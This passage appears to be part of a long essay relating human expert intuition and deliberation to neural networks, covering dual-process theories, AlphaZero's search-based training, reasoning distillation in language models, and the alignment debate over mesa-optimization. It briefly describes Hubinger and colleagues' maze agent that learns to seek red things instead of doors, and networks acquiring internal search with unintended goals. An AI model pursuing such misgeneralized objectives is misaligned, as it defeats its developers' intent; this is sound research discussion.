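Kahneman and Klein's conditions for replacing human judgment with a formula include a body of similar cases, a reliable and measurable criterion of success, and little risk that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. They did not write about neural networks, but training a network has corresponding requirements. The data must contain stable relationships between inputs and correct outputs, with enough examples to learn them from, and the feedback signal must reward the correct output.

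AlphaZero's training meets these requirements unusually well. The rules of chess never change, every game ends with a clear result, and the tree search provides feedback on each position. A network trained on records of human games instead learns to predict what people played, including their mistakes, so feedback that is excellent for imitating players can be poor for choosing the best move.

Networks may need less regularity than people do. Like Goldberg's models, a network with fixed weights gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same input, and with enough data it can learn relationships too weak for a person to notice. So a network may still do better than chance on a task where human intuition is unreliable, as long as the input contains some information about the answer.

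Kahneman and Klein's conditions don't determine which regularity a learner will pick up. In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes with red doors, the agent can get immediate and accurate feedback for reaching a door and still learn to go to red things rather than doors. Checking the conditions in the training mazes alone would not reveal this problem. Meeting them also doesn't guarantee that a network will detect a mismatch with its training, the way the officer in the burning house noticed that the fire was behaving oddly.

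Good data and feedback also don't determine how a network reaches its answer. Kahneman and Klein could assume that an immediate human judgment comes from recognition, since a person has little time to do anything else. But a network might search within a single forward pass, and training on good data and feedback could reward this as readily as recognition. A network's quick answers can therefore be reliable whether or not it searches internally.

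## Are intuition and deliberation separate systems, and does practice turn one into the other?

Kahneman and Klein treated expert intuition as recognition without settling how it relates to deliberation. Many psychologists think the two are different kinds of process, and some think the brain has a separate system for each. If the two are distinct, one could ask which of them a trained network resembles. But most accounts of skill hold that practice turns slow work into fast responses, in which case a quick answer may depend heavily on earlier deliberation.

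### Two types of thinking

Dual-process theories divide thinking into intuition and deliberation. In his popular book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman called the fast, effortless part System 1 and the slow, effortful part System 2. System 1 continually produces impressions and answers. System 2 checks them and usually accepts them, but sometimes works out a different answer.

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) gives a typical example. A small tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100 marbles, nine of them red. You win a prize if you draw a red marble. People often choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although the chance of winning is 9% with the large tray and 10% with the small one. On the standard account, System 1 produces the intuition to choose the large tray, and only people who make the effort to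 compare the ratios override it.

Evans and Stanovich (2013) state the theory more carefully in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. Stanovich introduced the names System 1 and System 2 in 1999, but he and Evans dropped them because intuition comes from many different systems. They refer instead to Type 1 and Type 2 processes, and distinguish the features that define each type from those that tend to accompany it.

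| | Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (reflective) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Needs no working memory; autonomous | Needs working memory; involves cognitive decoupling and mental simulation |
| Common but not essential | Fast, nonconscious, parallel, associative | Slow, conscious, serial, rule-based |

An autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears, whether or not the person wants it to. Cognitive decoupling means keeping an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one. A chess player needs it to think about the position after a bishop sacrifice while the bishop is still on its original square. Type 2 processing corresponds closely to deliberation. Type 1 processing includes emotional reactions, conditioning and innate responses as well as recognition.

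In this version of the theory, a Type 1 process supplies a default response, and Type 2 thinking may then intervene. Whether it does depends on the person's ability, how inclined they are to check first impressions, and how right the first answer feels. People who feel confident in their first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Other theorists, including Steven Sloman, think both types start at the same time and compete.

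Evans and Stanovich reject the common idea that intuition produces the errors and deliberation the right answers. Type 1 (intuitive) responses work well in what they call a benign environment, where the cues are useful and well practised and nobody exploits them. A supermarket that arranges its shelves to encourage impulse buying is a hostile environment. A chessboard is presumably hostile too when the opponent has set a trap that looks like a familiar opportunity.

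Some of the best-known evidence for two types of thinking comes from logic problems. In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. People accepted 89% of valid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but only 56% when it was not. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Both logic and belief influenced the answers.

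Evans and Stanovich concede that this conflict alone doesn't prove that two kinds of process are at work, because a single process could weigh logic against belief. They rely more on experiments that interfere with deliberation. When people had to answer quickly or hold something else in working memory, their answers depended more on belief and less on logic. If the added burden had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more, and both influences should have weakened. A defender of a single process could still say that people under pressure fall back on easier rules. Evans and Stanovich answer that the two kinds of response also differ in other ways. Correct answers are associated with higher cognitive ability when the problem requires abstract reasoning, and brain imaging shows activity in different areas when people override their beliefs.

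### Do the features go together?

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that the supposed features of each system do not reliably occur together, and that two-system theories lack conceptual clarity and good evidence. In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that nobody had shown four of these features to correlate: whether a process is conscious, intentional, controllable and efficient, meaning that it takes little mental effort. For example, a skilled typist types a word intentionally but finds each key almost without effort. They also argued that psychologists should abandon the division into two types.

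Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer raise a similar objection. Six either-or features can combine in 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 ways, but a strict two-type theory allows only two of those combinations. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer prefer a single account in which both intuition and deliberation follow rules.

Evans and Stanovich reply that they know of no theorist who claims such a perfect match, and that one feature is enough to separate the types. They agree that rules can describe both kinds of thinking, but say that two different mechanisms can each follow rules. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, objects that their model of default responses and interventions looks much like the single-process account they oppose.

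Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson gave Melnikoff and Bargh much the same answer, that the alignment of features is largely irrelevant to current versions of the theory. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) replied in *The Insidious Number Two* that a defining feature yields no predictions if it correlates with nothing else. They also quoted passages in which several of the five had continued to describe Type 1 processes as fast and undemanding and Type 2 processes as slow.

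Melnikoff and Bargh are right that the defenders need some correlations, but the working-memory definition does supply a few predictions. It implies that filling working memory with a second task should disrupt Type 2 thinking and largely spare Type 1. The defenders can no longer identify a process from its speed alone, however. Evans lists the belief that fast processing must be Type 1 among the fallacies about the theory, and deliberation can also be quick and casual.

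### Can intuition give the deliberate answer?

De Neys accepts that people both intuit and deliberate, but he rejects the assumption, which he calls exclusivity, that certain answers are available only through deliberation. In the experiments that test it most directly, people answer a problem twice, first against a deadline, often while memorizing something, and then with as much time as they like. Most people whose second answer was right had also been right the first time. If correct answers required deliberation, their first answers should usually have been wrong.

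Larger comparisons give similar results. When Lawson, Larrick and Soll restricted deliberation on a wide range of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell only from 62% to 52%. People who give the wrong answer also tend to be slower and less confident when logic conflicts with their intuition than when it does not, which suggests that they have some sense of the logical answer. De Neys admits that none of this can rule out exclusivity completely. However short the deadline, a critic can say that people deliberated before it, because the theory does not specify how many seconds intuition lasts. The same objection applies to fast chess, since players could still deliberate in the time they have.

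He also has a conceptual argument. Suppose System 2 intervenes whenever its answer conflicts with System 1's. It would have to work out its own answer first to discover the conflict, so it would already have intervened. Running both systems all the time would avoid the paradox but waste effort on every easy question. De Neys concludes that intuition itself must raise the alarm, and it can do this if both answers come to mind intuitively. He measures the resulting uncertainty as

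*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths of two competing intuitions, between 0 and 1. The person begins to deliberate when *U* rises above a threshold and stops when it falls below. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. Someone whose intuition for the large tray has a strength of 0.9 and whose intuition for the small tray has 0.3 will have an uncertainty of 0.4 and take the large tray without further thought. If years of working with fractions have raised the second strength to 0.8, the uncertainty is 0.9, and the person stops to think.

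This would explain why *Einstellung* is hard for players to notice in themselves. A familiar move that works produces a strong intuition, and a player who hasn't thought of a better move has no conflicting intuition, so they feel little uncertainty when they settle for the familiar one.

One weakness of the formula is that two faint intuitions create as much uncertainty as two strong ones. De Neys suggests multiplying *U* by both strengths, so that two intuitions of 0.1 would give 0.01 and two of 0.9 would give 0.81. But a new problem that brings nothing to mind would then have an uncertainty of 0, even though De Neys thinks such problems make people deliberate. The original formula gives them the maximum uncertainty of 1. De Neys presents the model as unfinished. Sherman and Klein (2023) object to its foundations, arguing that the two-system framework unnecessarily restricts models of thinking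 and that De Neys's adjustments make the framework less simple and harder to falsify.

De Neys's view matters for understanding experts because he thinks correct intuitions begin as deliberate answers and become automatic with enough practice. An eight-year-old works out 3 × 10 by adding three tens, while an adult just knows the answer. Correct intuitions may also come without reasons. In one experiment, people who gave a correct first answer often struggled to justify it until they had time to deliberate. De Neys acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that practice makes reasoning automatic in this way, although a few training studies look promising.

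### Stored values and planning

Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards, offers a more exact version of the distinction. A model-free method stores a value for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest value. A model-based method stores what each action leads to and works out the values when it needs them, which makes it a form of look-ahead search. A common model-free rule updates a stored value *Q* after each action:

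*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The agent has taken action *a* in situation *s*, received reward *r* and arrived in situation *s*′. The maximum is the best stored value available in *s*′, *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards, and *α* sets how far the stored value moves towards the new estimate. The agent learns an action's value by taking it often enough, without having to predict where it leads.

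The two methods differ most when the value of an outcome changes. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever brings food worth 5, and the food then becomes worthless to it. A planner that knows the lever brings this food will immediately compute a value of 0. The stored value, with *α* = 0.1 and no later rewards, drops only to 4.5 after the first worthless reward and is still about 1.7 after ten.

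After moderate training to press a lever for food, rats press less once the food has lost its value, but after very long training they keep pressing. Yin and colleagues found that these two patterns depend on different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum never formed the habit, however long they trained. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum made even briefly trained rats behave habitually. This is better evidence for separate systems than a list of features, because each kind of damage removes one pattern of behaviour and leaves the other.

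An animal with two systems needs some way to choose between them when they disagree. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes stored values as simple to use, and planning as a more flexible and efficient use of limited experience. It proposes that the brain tracks how uncertain each system's estimates are and lets the less uncertain one control behaviour.

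A small calculation shows why control should pass from planning to stored values. Suppose that after *n* trials the variance of the stored value is 100/*n* and the variance of the planner's estimate is 4 + 10/*n*. The planner learns faster, but the 4 doesn't shrink with more trials because it comes from shortcuts in the planner's calculations. Planning is more reliable for the first 22 trials, and the stored value is more reliable from the 23rd onwards. Longer chains of consequences would make the planner's calculations less accurate, so control should pass to the stored value sooner.

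Daw and colleagues' proposal shares a difficulty with the older theories that De Neys criticizes. If the brain must run the planner to find out how uncertain the planner is, relying on the stored value saves no work. An estimate of the planner's reliability that took little computation would solve this, but it could be wrong. Low uncertainty can also be misleading, as when the overtrained rat's stored value is very precise but out of date.

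*Effect on Movement Selection of an Evolving Sensory Representation* (Shah and Barto, 2009) applies the same idea to skill learning. In this account, control moves from planning areas of the cortex to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. The planning areas need a lot of computation but little experience, while the basal ganglia are thought to use a simpler method.

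A chess master's recognition resembles stored values in that the master does not work out the consequences again. But recognition is much less rigid than a rat's habit, because the slots in a template let the master adapt a familiar plan to a new position.

### What practice stores

The reinforcement learning account explains when control should shift between systems, but not much about what a practised person remembers. In Gordon Logan's instance theory, published in 1988, memory stores a separate instance each time a person solves a problem. When the problem comes up again, the person starts to work it out while all the stored instances race to supply the remembered answer. Whichever process finishes first determines the response. Practice can therefore speed up responses without making the calculation faster, because having more instances makes it more likely that at least one will be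 retrieved quickly.

Suppose working out an answer always takes four seconds, and each instance takes a random time to retrieve, exponentially distributed with an average of eight seconds. With *n* instances, the probability of retrieving at least one before working out the answer is 1 − e<sup>−4*n*/8</sup>.

| Stored instances | Memory answers first | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 3.1 seconds |
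| 5 | 92% | 1.5 seconds |
| 10 | 99% | 0.8 seconds |

Response times fall quickly at first and then more slowly, as they do in many studies of practice. Logan tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge statements such as "A + 2 = C". Beginners count through the letters, so they take longer when the number is larger. After many repetitions of the same problems, the size of the number hardly matters. But people go back to counting when they get new letters, which shows that they had learned particular answers rather than a faster way to count.

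The theory therefore fits multiplication tables better than middle-game chess, where positions rarely repeat exactly. A chess player also needs to respond to positions that only resemble earlier ones, and in chunking theory players can do this because they store parts of positions in memory. In both theories, an answer that someone first had to work out can later come from memory, and the final response may not show whether the person worked it out or remembered it.

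### Do experts stop deliberating?

Stuart Dreyfus, an operations researcher, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, described a more complete change. In their account, first published in 1980, a learner passes through five stages. A novice follows rules that apply regardless of context, such as slowing to a certain speed before a bend. An advanced beginner also notices cues that only experience teaches, and a competent performer chooses a goal and works out how to reach it. A proficient performer sees intuitively what matters but still decides what to do about it, while an expert acts without deciding. An expert driver, for example, feels that the car is going too fast and eases off the accelerator. The brothers thought people who cling to rules get stuck at the competent stage.

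Gobet and Chassy object that there is no evidence for distinct stages, and that experts often solve problems slowly, as when chess players search ahead. The chess experiments support the second point, since even grandmasters played better with more time to think.

Defenders of the Dreyfus account reply that it does allow experts to reflect on their intuitions, which the brothers called deliberative rationality. Stuart Dreyfus also argued in 1982 that calculation is feasible in chess but not in most other skills, because a future chess position is as complete and objective as the present one, so a player can judge it intuitively. This is a reasonable warning against generalizing from chess, but the commander on the overpass also rejected several ways of securing the woman because he imagined what each would do to her. The account describes routine expert work well but difficult cases poorly.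 Practice reduces how often experts have to deliberate, which leaves them more effort for problems that are still hard.

### How search trains the first guess

Researchers can only infer the transfer from deliberation to intuition in people, but AlphaZero's programmers specified it. AlphaZero's training is a form of expert iteration, Anthony and colleagues' name for a loop in which a network and a search improve each other. Because the training rules are known exactly, researchers can trace how an answer found by search becomes the network's immediate response.

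At each position *s* in a simulation, the search program selects the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* *P*(*s*, *a*) √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *P* is the probability the network gives the move in a single forward pass, in effect its first guess. *Q* is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through the move so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. *N*(*s*, *a*) counts the visits to the move, *N*(*s*) counts the visits to all moves together, and *c* sets the weight given to *P*. The second term favours moves with a high *P* and few visits. It shrinks as visits to a move accumulate, so the search relies increasingly on *Q*.

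The share of visits each move received becomes the training target:

*π*(*a*) = *N*(*s*, *a*)<sup>1/*τ*</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*s*, *b*)<sup>1/*τ*</sup>

With *τ* = 1 these are the proportions, and smaller values favour the most visited move more strongly. Anthony and colleagues found that a network trained on the proportions played better than one trained only on the move the search chose. The proportions also show which other moves were nearly as good.

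Suppose the position with the bishop sacrifice comes up in training, and the network ranks a quiet knight move above the sacrifice. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the search runs only ten simulations with *c* = 1, that every simulation of a given move returns the same value, and that unvisited moves have a value of 0.

| Move | First guess | Value in the search | Visits | Training target | Next first guess |
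|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight move | 0.70 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Bishop sacrifice | 0.20 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| Pawn move | 0.10 | Not examined | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The first four simulations go to the knight move. Its score has then fallen to 0.1 + 0.70 × 2/5 = 0.38, while the sacrifice has 0 + 0.20 × 2/1 = 0.40, so the fifth simulation goes to the sacrifice. That simulation returns a value of 0.5, and the sacrifice receives all the remaining visits.

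Training must now move the network's probabilities towards the target. The network gives each move a raw score, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total to get probabilities. The part of AlphaZero's training formula that compares **p** with **π** falls fastest when the scores move in the direction *π* − *p*, so training changes each score in proportion to that difference. With a step size of 2, the sacrifice's score rises by 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the scores of the knight and pawn moves fall by 0.6 and 0.2. This multiplies the three probabilities by e<sup>0.8</sup>, e<sup>−0.6</sup> and e<sup>−0.2</sup>, and dividing by the new total gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.49 and the knight move 0.42.

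The network now ranks the sacrifice first in this position without any search. If the search runs again from the new probabilities, it tries the sacrifice first and gives it eight of the ten visits, so the next target for that move is 0.8. Each round of search starts from what the network learned from the previous round, so it can use more of its visits to examine what happens after the sacrifice.

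In most positions, the search improves on the network that guides it by applying the network further along the line. In the example, a network may misjudge the sacrifice from the starting position but give a good estimate once the queen is beside the exposed king, because that position is easier to judge. The search uses that later estimate to evaluate the first move. The results of finished games then correct the network's estimates.

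Real training takes far smaller steps and changes weights that the network uses for every position. One update therefore affects many similar positions a little, so the process is more like learning a pattern than storing Logan's separate instances. Training can also teach mistakes. If the simulations had missed the king's escape, the network would have learned to make an unsound sacrifice without searching.

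Selective search also risks never examining a good move, as happened with the pawn move in the example. Plaat recalls that chess programmers insisted for decades on trying every move, because a harmless-looking move can begin a deep attack, and that a method that deliberately left moves out shocked them. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's guesses at the start of each search, so that it occasionally examines moves it would otherwise neglect.

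### Training a language model to skip the reasoning

A reasoning trace can supply training examples, just as a tree search can. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu, Xu, Weston and Kulikov had a language model write intermediate text before answering, kept the answers it reached consistently, and trained it to give those answers directly. This worked for some tasks, such as ignoring irrelevant opinions in a question, but failed on math word problems that the model had solved step by step. Evidently, this kind of practice cannot turn every procedure into a direct answer.

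Deng, Choi and Shieber had more success in the same year by removing the steps gradually. They first trained GPT-2 Small to write out the working of a multiplication, then deleted a little more of the working at each stage until only the answer remained. The model could then multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any working. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed beyond four digits. The written steps had apparently led the model to a method it would not have learned from the answers alone.

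Such a model cannot have memorized the products, because there are far too many pairs of nine-digit numbers. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers by this method. The model computed products of pairs of digits, stored them internally and retrieved them to compute later digits of the answer. So it still did part of the working it no longer wrote out. These are small models trained on a narrow task, and multiplication involves no choice between alternatives, so the finding does not show that a model can compress look-ahead search in the same way.

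Training can produce a fast answer in at least two ways. It may replace the slow work with a learned response, as in Logan's theory, or it may move some of that work inside the forward pass. AlphaZero's training target rewards both equally.

A system can therefore act without searching even though it learned its responses from search. Switching off AlphaZero's tree search shows how well the network plays without it, but the network was trained on the results of millions of earlier searches. So people who argue that skill comes mostly from heuristics can't treat good play without search as evidence that the system could have become skilled without it.

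The distinction matters when circumstances change. If a new rule made the bishop sacrifice illegal or useless, a network that had only learned the response would keep proposing it, like the overtrained rat at the lever. The tree search would apply the new rule in its simulations and could show that the attack no longer worked, though it would still rely on the network's old evaluations of the positions it reached.

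## What have alignment researchers inferred from human experts?

Training on the results of tree search can enable AlphaZero's network to suggest a move in one forward pass, much as years of analysis let a chess master play an opening in seconds. Some alignment researchers expect trained networks in general to work this way, storing the results of search but doing little search themselves. Others expect networks to learn to search, based on what people can do. Much of this debate took place in essays and comment threads in 2022 and relied more on reasoning about training and network design than on experiments.

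### The grandmaster with one second to move

The comparison is most explicit in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, which uses the example of a grandmaster who has to choose each move in one second. The argument has four premises:

1. In one second, the grandmaster relies on heuristics and probably does not carry out a sophisticated tree search.
2. Years of play shaped these heuristics, and that play included many explicit searches with more time.
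3. The grandmaster's moves therefore approximate the results of search, although the grandmaster is not searching at that moment.
4. A network in a single forward pass is in a similar position, because training has shaped its responses and it has little room to work anything out.

Some alignment researchers have inferred from human experts that a trained network will contain a messy collection of heuristics, some of which resemble parts of a search, but no clearly separate search program.

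The human evidence supports the first two premises fairly well. Grandmasters usually find good moves in blitz, and one second leaves even less room for search than blitz. The evidence only partly supports the essay's further claim that players skip more and more steps of their search as they improve, for example because they already know the best play for the next five rounds. The masters in Gobet's Swiss sample considered fewer first moves than the Class A players but followed them further. People can develop better heuristics and deeper search together, and perhaps networks can too.

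The fourth premise is about how networks are built, so facts about grandmasters can't establish it. The essay supports it with separate reasons, mainly about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer with *n* layers could carry out at most about *n* steps of a tree search, and would probably make better choices if it used those layers for heuristics. It also can't send a layer's output back through the same layer, so it would need to learn a separate copy of any step it had to repeat. Finally, a layer can do many computations at once, which favours compressed heuristics over a procedure in which each step depends on the previous result.

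The essay allows that a transformer could run a short internal search, with different heuristics at each stage, because each layer adds its results to a running record that later layers can read.

One commenter thought that two of the reasons conflict, because if a layer can do so much at once, the network has room for a copy of the search step in every layer, particularly if a general search process helps with many tasks. Someone who appears to be one of the essay's authors replied that the copies would probably still be a poor use of space, but that this was very uncertain. The commenter's objection is reasonable, since the essay shows that search takes up a lot of a transformer's capacity but doesn't estimate how much the transformer would gain from it.

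The essay is also inconsistent about what counts as a mesa-optimizer. It says the grandmaster is not optimizing during that one second, but that current transformers, which supposedly work the same way, already do mesa-optimization. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a system that only approximates the results of search is not an optimizer. The essay focuses more on a gradual scale of planning ability. Language models that reason step by step are at the low end, models with memory for planning are in the middle, and an AI that simulates large parts of the world and searches over the outcomes is at the top. On this view, networks become optimizers gradually, so researchers would have more time to study the danger while it is small, but would find it harder to build a general tool for detecting it.

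### Knapsacks, mazes and chess

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* also makes some predictions that could turn out to be wrong. One concerns the knapsack problem, in which you choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. A standard exact method, dynamic programming, fills in a table of the best value *V* obtainable from the first *i* items within each weight limit *c*:

*V*(*i*, *c*) = max[*V*(*i* − 1, *c*), *V*(*i* − 1, *c* − *w*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *v*<sub>*i*</sub>]

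Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub> and *v*<sub>*i*</sub> are the weight and value of item *i*. The first option leaves the item out, and the second takes it if it fits. Suppose the limit is 10, one item weighs 6 and is worth 30, and two others weigh 5 and are worth 20 each. A simple heuristic would start with the item with the highest value per unit of weight. That item weighs 6 and leaves no room for the others, so the total is 30. Dynamic programming selects the other two, for a total of 40.

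The essay predicts that networks trained on such problems will learn heuristics that have something in common with dynamic programming and recursive search, rather than either method itself. A good heuristic could also solve this small example, so testing the prediction requires looking inside the network for something like the table. One commenter instead expected a network with enough layers for the size of the problem to learn dynamic programming. This is plausible because each row of the table depends only on the row before, so the network could compute one row per layer. The apparent author replied that finding this would considerably change their view of mesa-optimization.

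The essay makes the same prediction for networks trained to solve mazes or play chess. It also predicts that GPT-3, an early large language model, chooses chess moves mostly by heuristics learned from its training data and uses different internal mechanisms for Go, even though a tree search could play both games.

The chess and maze predictions are hard to refute, because a network could count as having heuristics with aspects of search whether it compares three moves or none. The knapsack prediction is better because it rules out specific methods. The prediction about chess and Go is the most useful, since anyone who expects networks to learn general-purpose search should expect the two games to share some machinery.

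Another researcher leaned the opposite way after hearing that the language model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess quite strongly. This researcher, who worked on Jenner, Kapur and colleagues' study of a chess network, recalls that the play seemed strong enough to make some form of internal search plausible. Intuition and search could each explain strong play, so playing strength can't settle whether the model searches.

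Some commenters thought a counterexample already existed. Several papers had reported that transformers can carry out something like gradient descent, the repeated adjustment of numbers to reduce an error, within a forward pass. Networks also learn by gradient descent during training. In one experiment, a 12-layer transformer received example inputs and outputs, then predicted new outputs about as well as a small network trained on the same examples for 5,000 steps. Twelve layers cannot perform 5,000 steps in sequence, so the transformer must have reached similar answers in some other way, perhaps by a more efficient kind of optimization.

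*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* points out how artificial the task was in a related paper by von Oswald and colleagues. The model saw pairs of numbers such as (0.2, 0.462) and (0.4, 0.924), in which the second number is 2.31 times the first. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay, argues that training should rarely discover optimization algorithms that run in loops. Its author briefly thought that one of these papers refuted this view, but then decided it did not, because the paper's result was a strange variant of gradient descent in a simplified one-layer transformer. The papers do show that it is too strong to claim networks can't optimize internally, but they provide little evidence about networks trained on ordinary text or on games.

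### Does search pay for itself?

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues against a reason Hubinger and colleagues gave for expecting mesa-optimizers. They argued that training tends to favour simple programs, and that when a task requires very complicated behaviour, a program that searches for good actions can be much shorter than one that stores the right action for every situation, so training should favour search. For example, a short program that looks ahead could replace a book of memorized chess openings.

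Vendrov objects that a short program may take far too long to run. Kolmogorov complexity measures a behaviour's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, regardless of running time. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. The program is tiny, but sorting ten different items takes 10! = 3,628,800 shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is worth more than a computer's. Training a network instead means searching for the best approximate answer within fixed limits on computation and memory. In Vendrov's illustration, those limits are 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results.

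His argument has three premises: the budget is fixed, search uses up part of it, and training rewards good answers much more than short programs. It follows that a network will search only where search improves its answers more than any other use of the same computation. Suppose judging a chess position well takes ten of the 50 steps. The network could make at most five such judgments in sequence, although it could judge several positions side by side. Whether that works better than using all 50 steps on the current position depends on the game, so we can't predict it from the argument alone.

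The third premise has drawn the most technical criticism. Vendrov thinks that training favours small weights, not short programs. AlphaZero's training formula explicitly includes a preference for small weights. He also argued that if trained networks were short programs, it should be possible to shrink GPT-3 to between a tenth and a hundredth of its size, whereas by a rough 2022 estimate, people could only about halve a model before its performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a network can have a lot of freedom in its weights without having individual weights that can be deleted. He also had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and simplicity may be nearly the same thing. Vendrov agreed that this would be a crux.

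If Vendrov is right, the preference for search comes from human programmers. He concludes that an AI that acts on its own after end-to-end training may be safer than one that only writes code on request, because the code would reflect the human preference for explicit search with a simple objective. He labels this part of his essay speculative.

Another commenter, tailcalled, asked why a network must have either pure search or none, and suggested that it could learn many heuristics about what usually works and use them to search much more efficiently. Psychological evidence suggests that chess players do something close to this. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree and that networks may already do something similar. But he would not call five steps of gradient descent in a space of a billion parameters very search-like, because the result would depend mostly on whatever chose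 the starting point and the error signal.

### How much of the work is search?

*Searching for Search* suggests measuring that share by asking where the bits of optimization come from. Picking one solution from 2<sup>*N*</sup> candidates takes *N* bits.

In a typical chess position with 35 legal moves, choosing one takes log₂ 35, or about 5.1 bits of information. If recognition narrows the moves to four, it supplies log₂(35/4), or about 3.1 bits, leaving 2 bits for comparing the four. Over five plies, recognition supplies about 15.6 of 25.6 bits. It reduces more than 50 million sequences to 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024, which is still many more than a master usually examines. By this measure, recognition does most of the narrowing but leaves a substantial part to search or further heuristics. The measure doesn't show whether the best move is among those kept. In the *Einstellung* experiments, the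 familiar pattern narrowed the options very efficiently but often excluded the best one.

The essay also describes people as searching over chunks, which leave a master with fewer things to consider than a beginner has. Its claim that this advantage disappears completely on random boards is an overstatement, but its argument only requires that chunks compress real positions much better than random ones.

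People can also search over constraints instead of solutions. If an opponent threatens the queen in chess, every good plan has to deal with the threat, so a player can start by looking for ways to do that and ignore most other moves. Some constraints apply to many goals. For example, most plans for a long journey include booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination.

A network that searched this way might represent threats and subproblems without ever representing the list of complete candidate moves that a researcher would probably look for.

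### Is planning a shopping trip a kind of search?

John Wentworth models search on the way people use constraints. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), he complains that people who are sceptical about search in networks picture only "babble and prune", in which a system generates candidates and throws out the bad ones.

His example is a person planning a trip to buy groceries. There are a dozen stores in different places, so the person can choose one later. Their calendar is nearly full, so they look for a free time first. Frozen food has to get home quickly, so the trip should come at the end of the day, and the store should be near the last appointment. The person considers hardly any complete plans, because each constraint rules out many of them at once.

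Finding a plan that works takes far fewer tries when its features can be settled separately. Suppose a plan has six features, and for each feature one option in ten works. A random complete plan succeeds about once in a million tries, whereas settling each feature separately takes about ten tries per feature, or 60 in total. In chess, the features often can't be separated, because the value of a move depends on the reply.

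Leon Lang objected that chess players do sometimes list possible moves, evaluate them and look further at the best. He recalled an interview in which Magnus Carlsen said that he searches fairly exhaustively in some positions, with effort. Wentworth answered that listing candidates is fine once a person has reduced the problem to a small one, but that reducing it is most of the work. De Groot's players fit this description quite well, since they oriented themselves before trying out a few moves.

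For Wentworth, the defining feature of general-purpose search is that it can take in a new goal. A method for finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can also find one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so it can call on itself to solve parts of the longer journey. It can also produce its own heuristics by temporarily ignoring some constraints. In a maze without walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line. The search method A* uses that distance to decide where to explore next, choosing the place with the lowest

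*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the distance already travelled and *h* the straight-line distance to the exit. A junction with *g* = 6 and *h* = 5 comes before one with *g* = 4 and *h* = 9, because 11 is less than 13. The same trick works for any exit, and dropping constraints works for many problems besides mazes. Wentworth concludes that heuristics and general-purpose search are not rivals.

Wentworth then argues that training should produce this kind of search, because training favours compact solutions and a system that meets many kinds of problem needs general methods. One procedure that can take in any goal, including subgoals it sets itself, is more compact than a separate procedure for each. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis added that systems often face problems unlike any they have met before, so memorized answers fail and generality is a direct advantage. Wentworth agreed that this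 point had been missing.

Vendrov called the existence of general methods for producing heuristics a strong argument, and said the essay had moved him substantially towards expecting something like A* inside networks, despite the computation it requires. But he accepted the argument about subproblems only for recurrent networks, which can run the same layers repeatedly, and he still rejected the argument from compactness. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* also warns that its arguments would need rethinking if networks became more recurrent. Both sides' predictions therefore depend on the network's design, and a finding about one design may not apply to another.

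### Steam engines and accumulated culture

Hubinger and colleagues give the most general human example in this debate, treating people themselves as mesa-optimizers. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes. Plants mostly carry out responses that evolution selected, but humans also make plans, often for goals of their own. If one optimization process could produce a system that does its own searching, then training a network might do so too, though the example doesn't show how likely that is.

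Vendrov thinks the example is misleading because a genome holds little information compared with a brain, so evolution had to favour compact designs. Current networks have abundant parameters and no such bottleneck. A commenter under his essay replied that he was overestimating the bottleneck and that search seems central to what humans can do. The commenter challenged Vendrov, if he disagreed, to describe an algorithm that is about as capable as a human but doesn't search.

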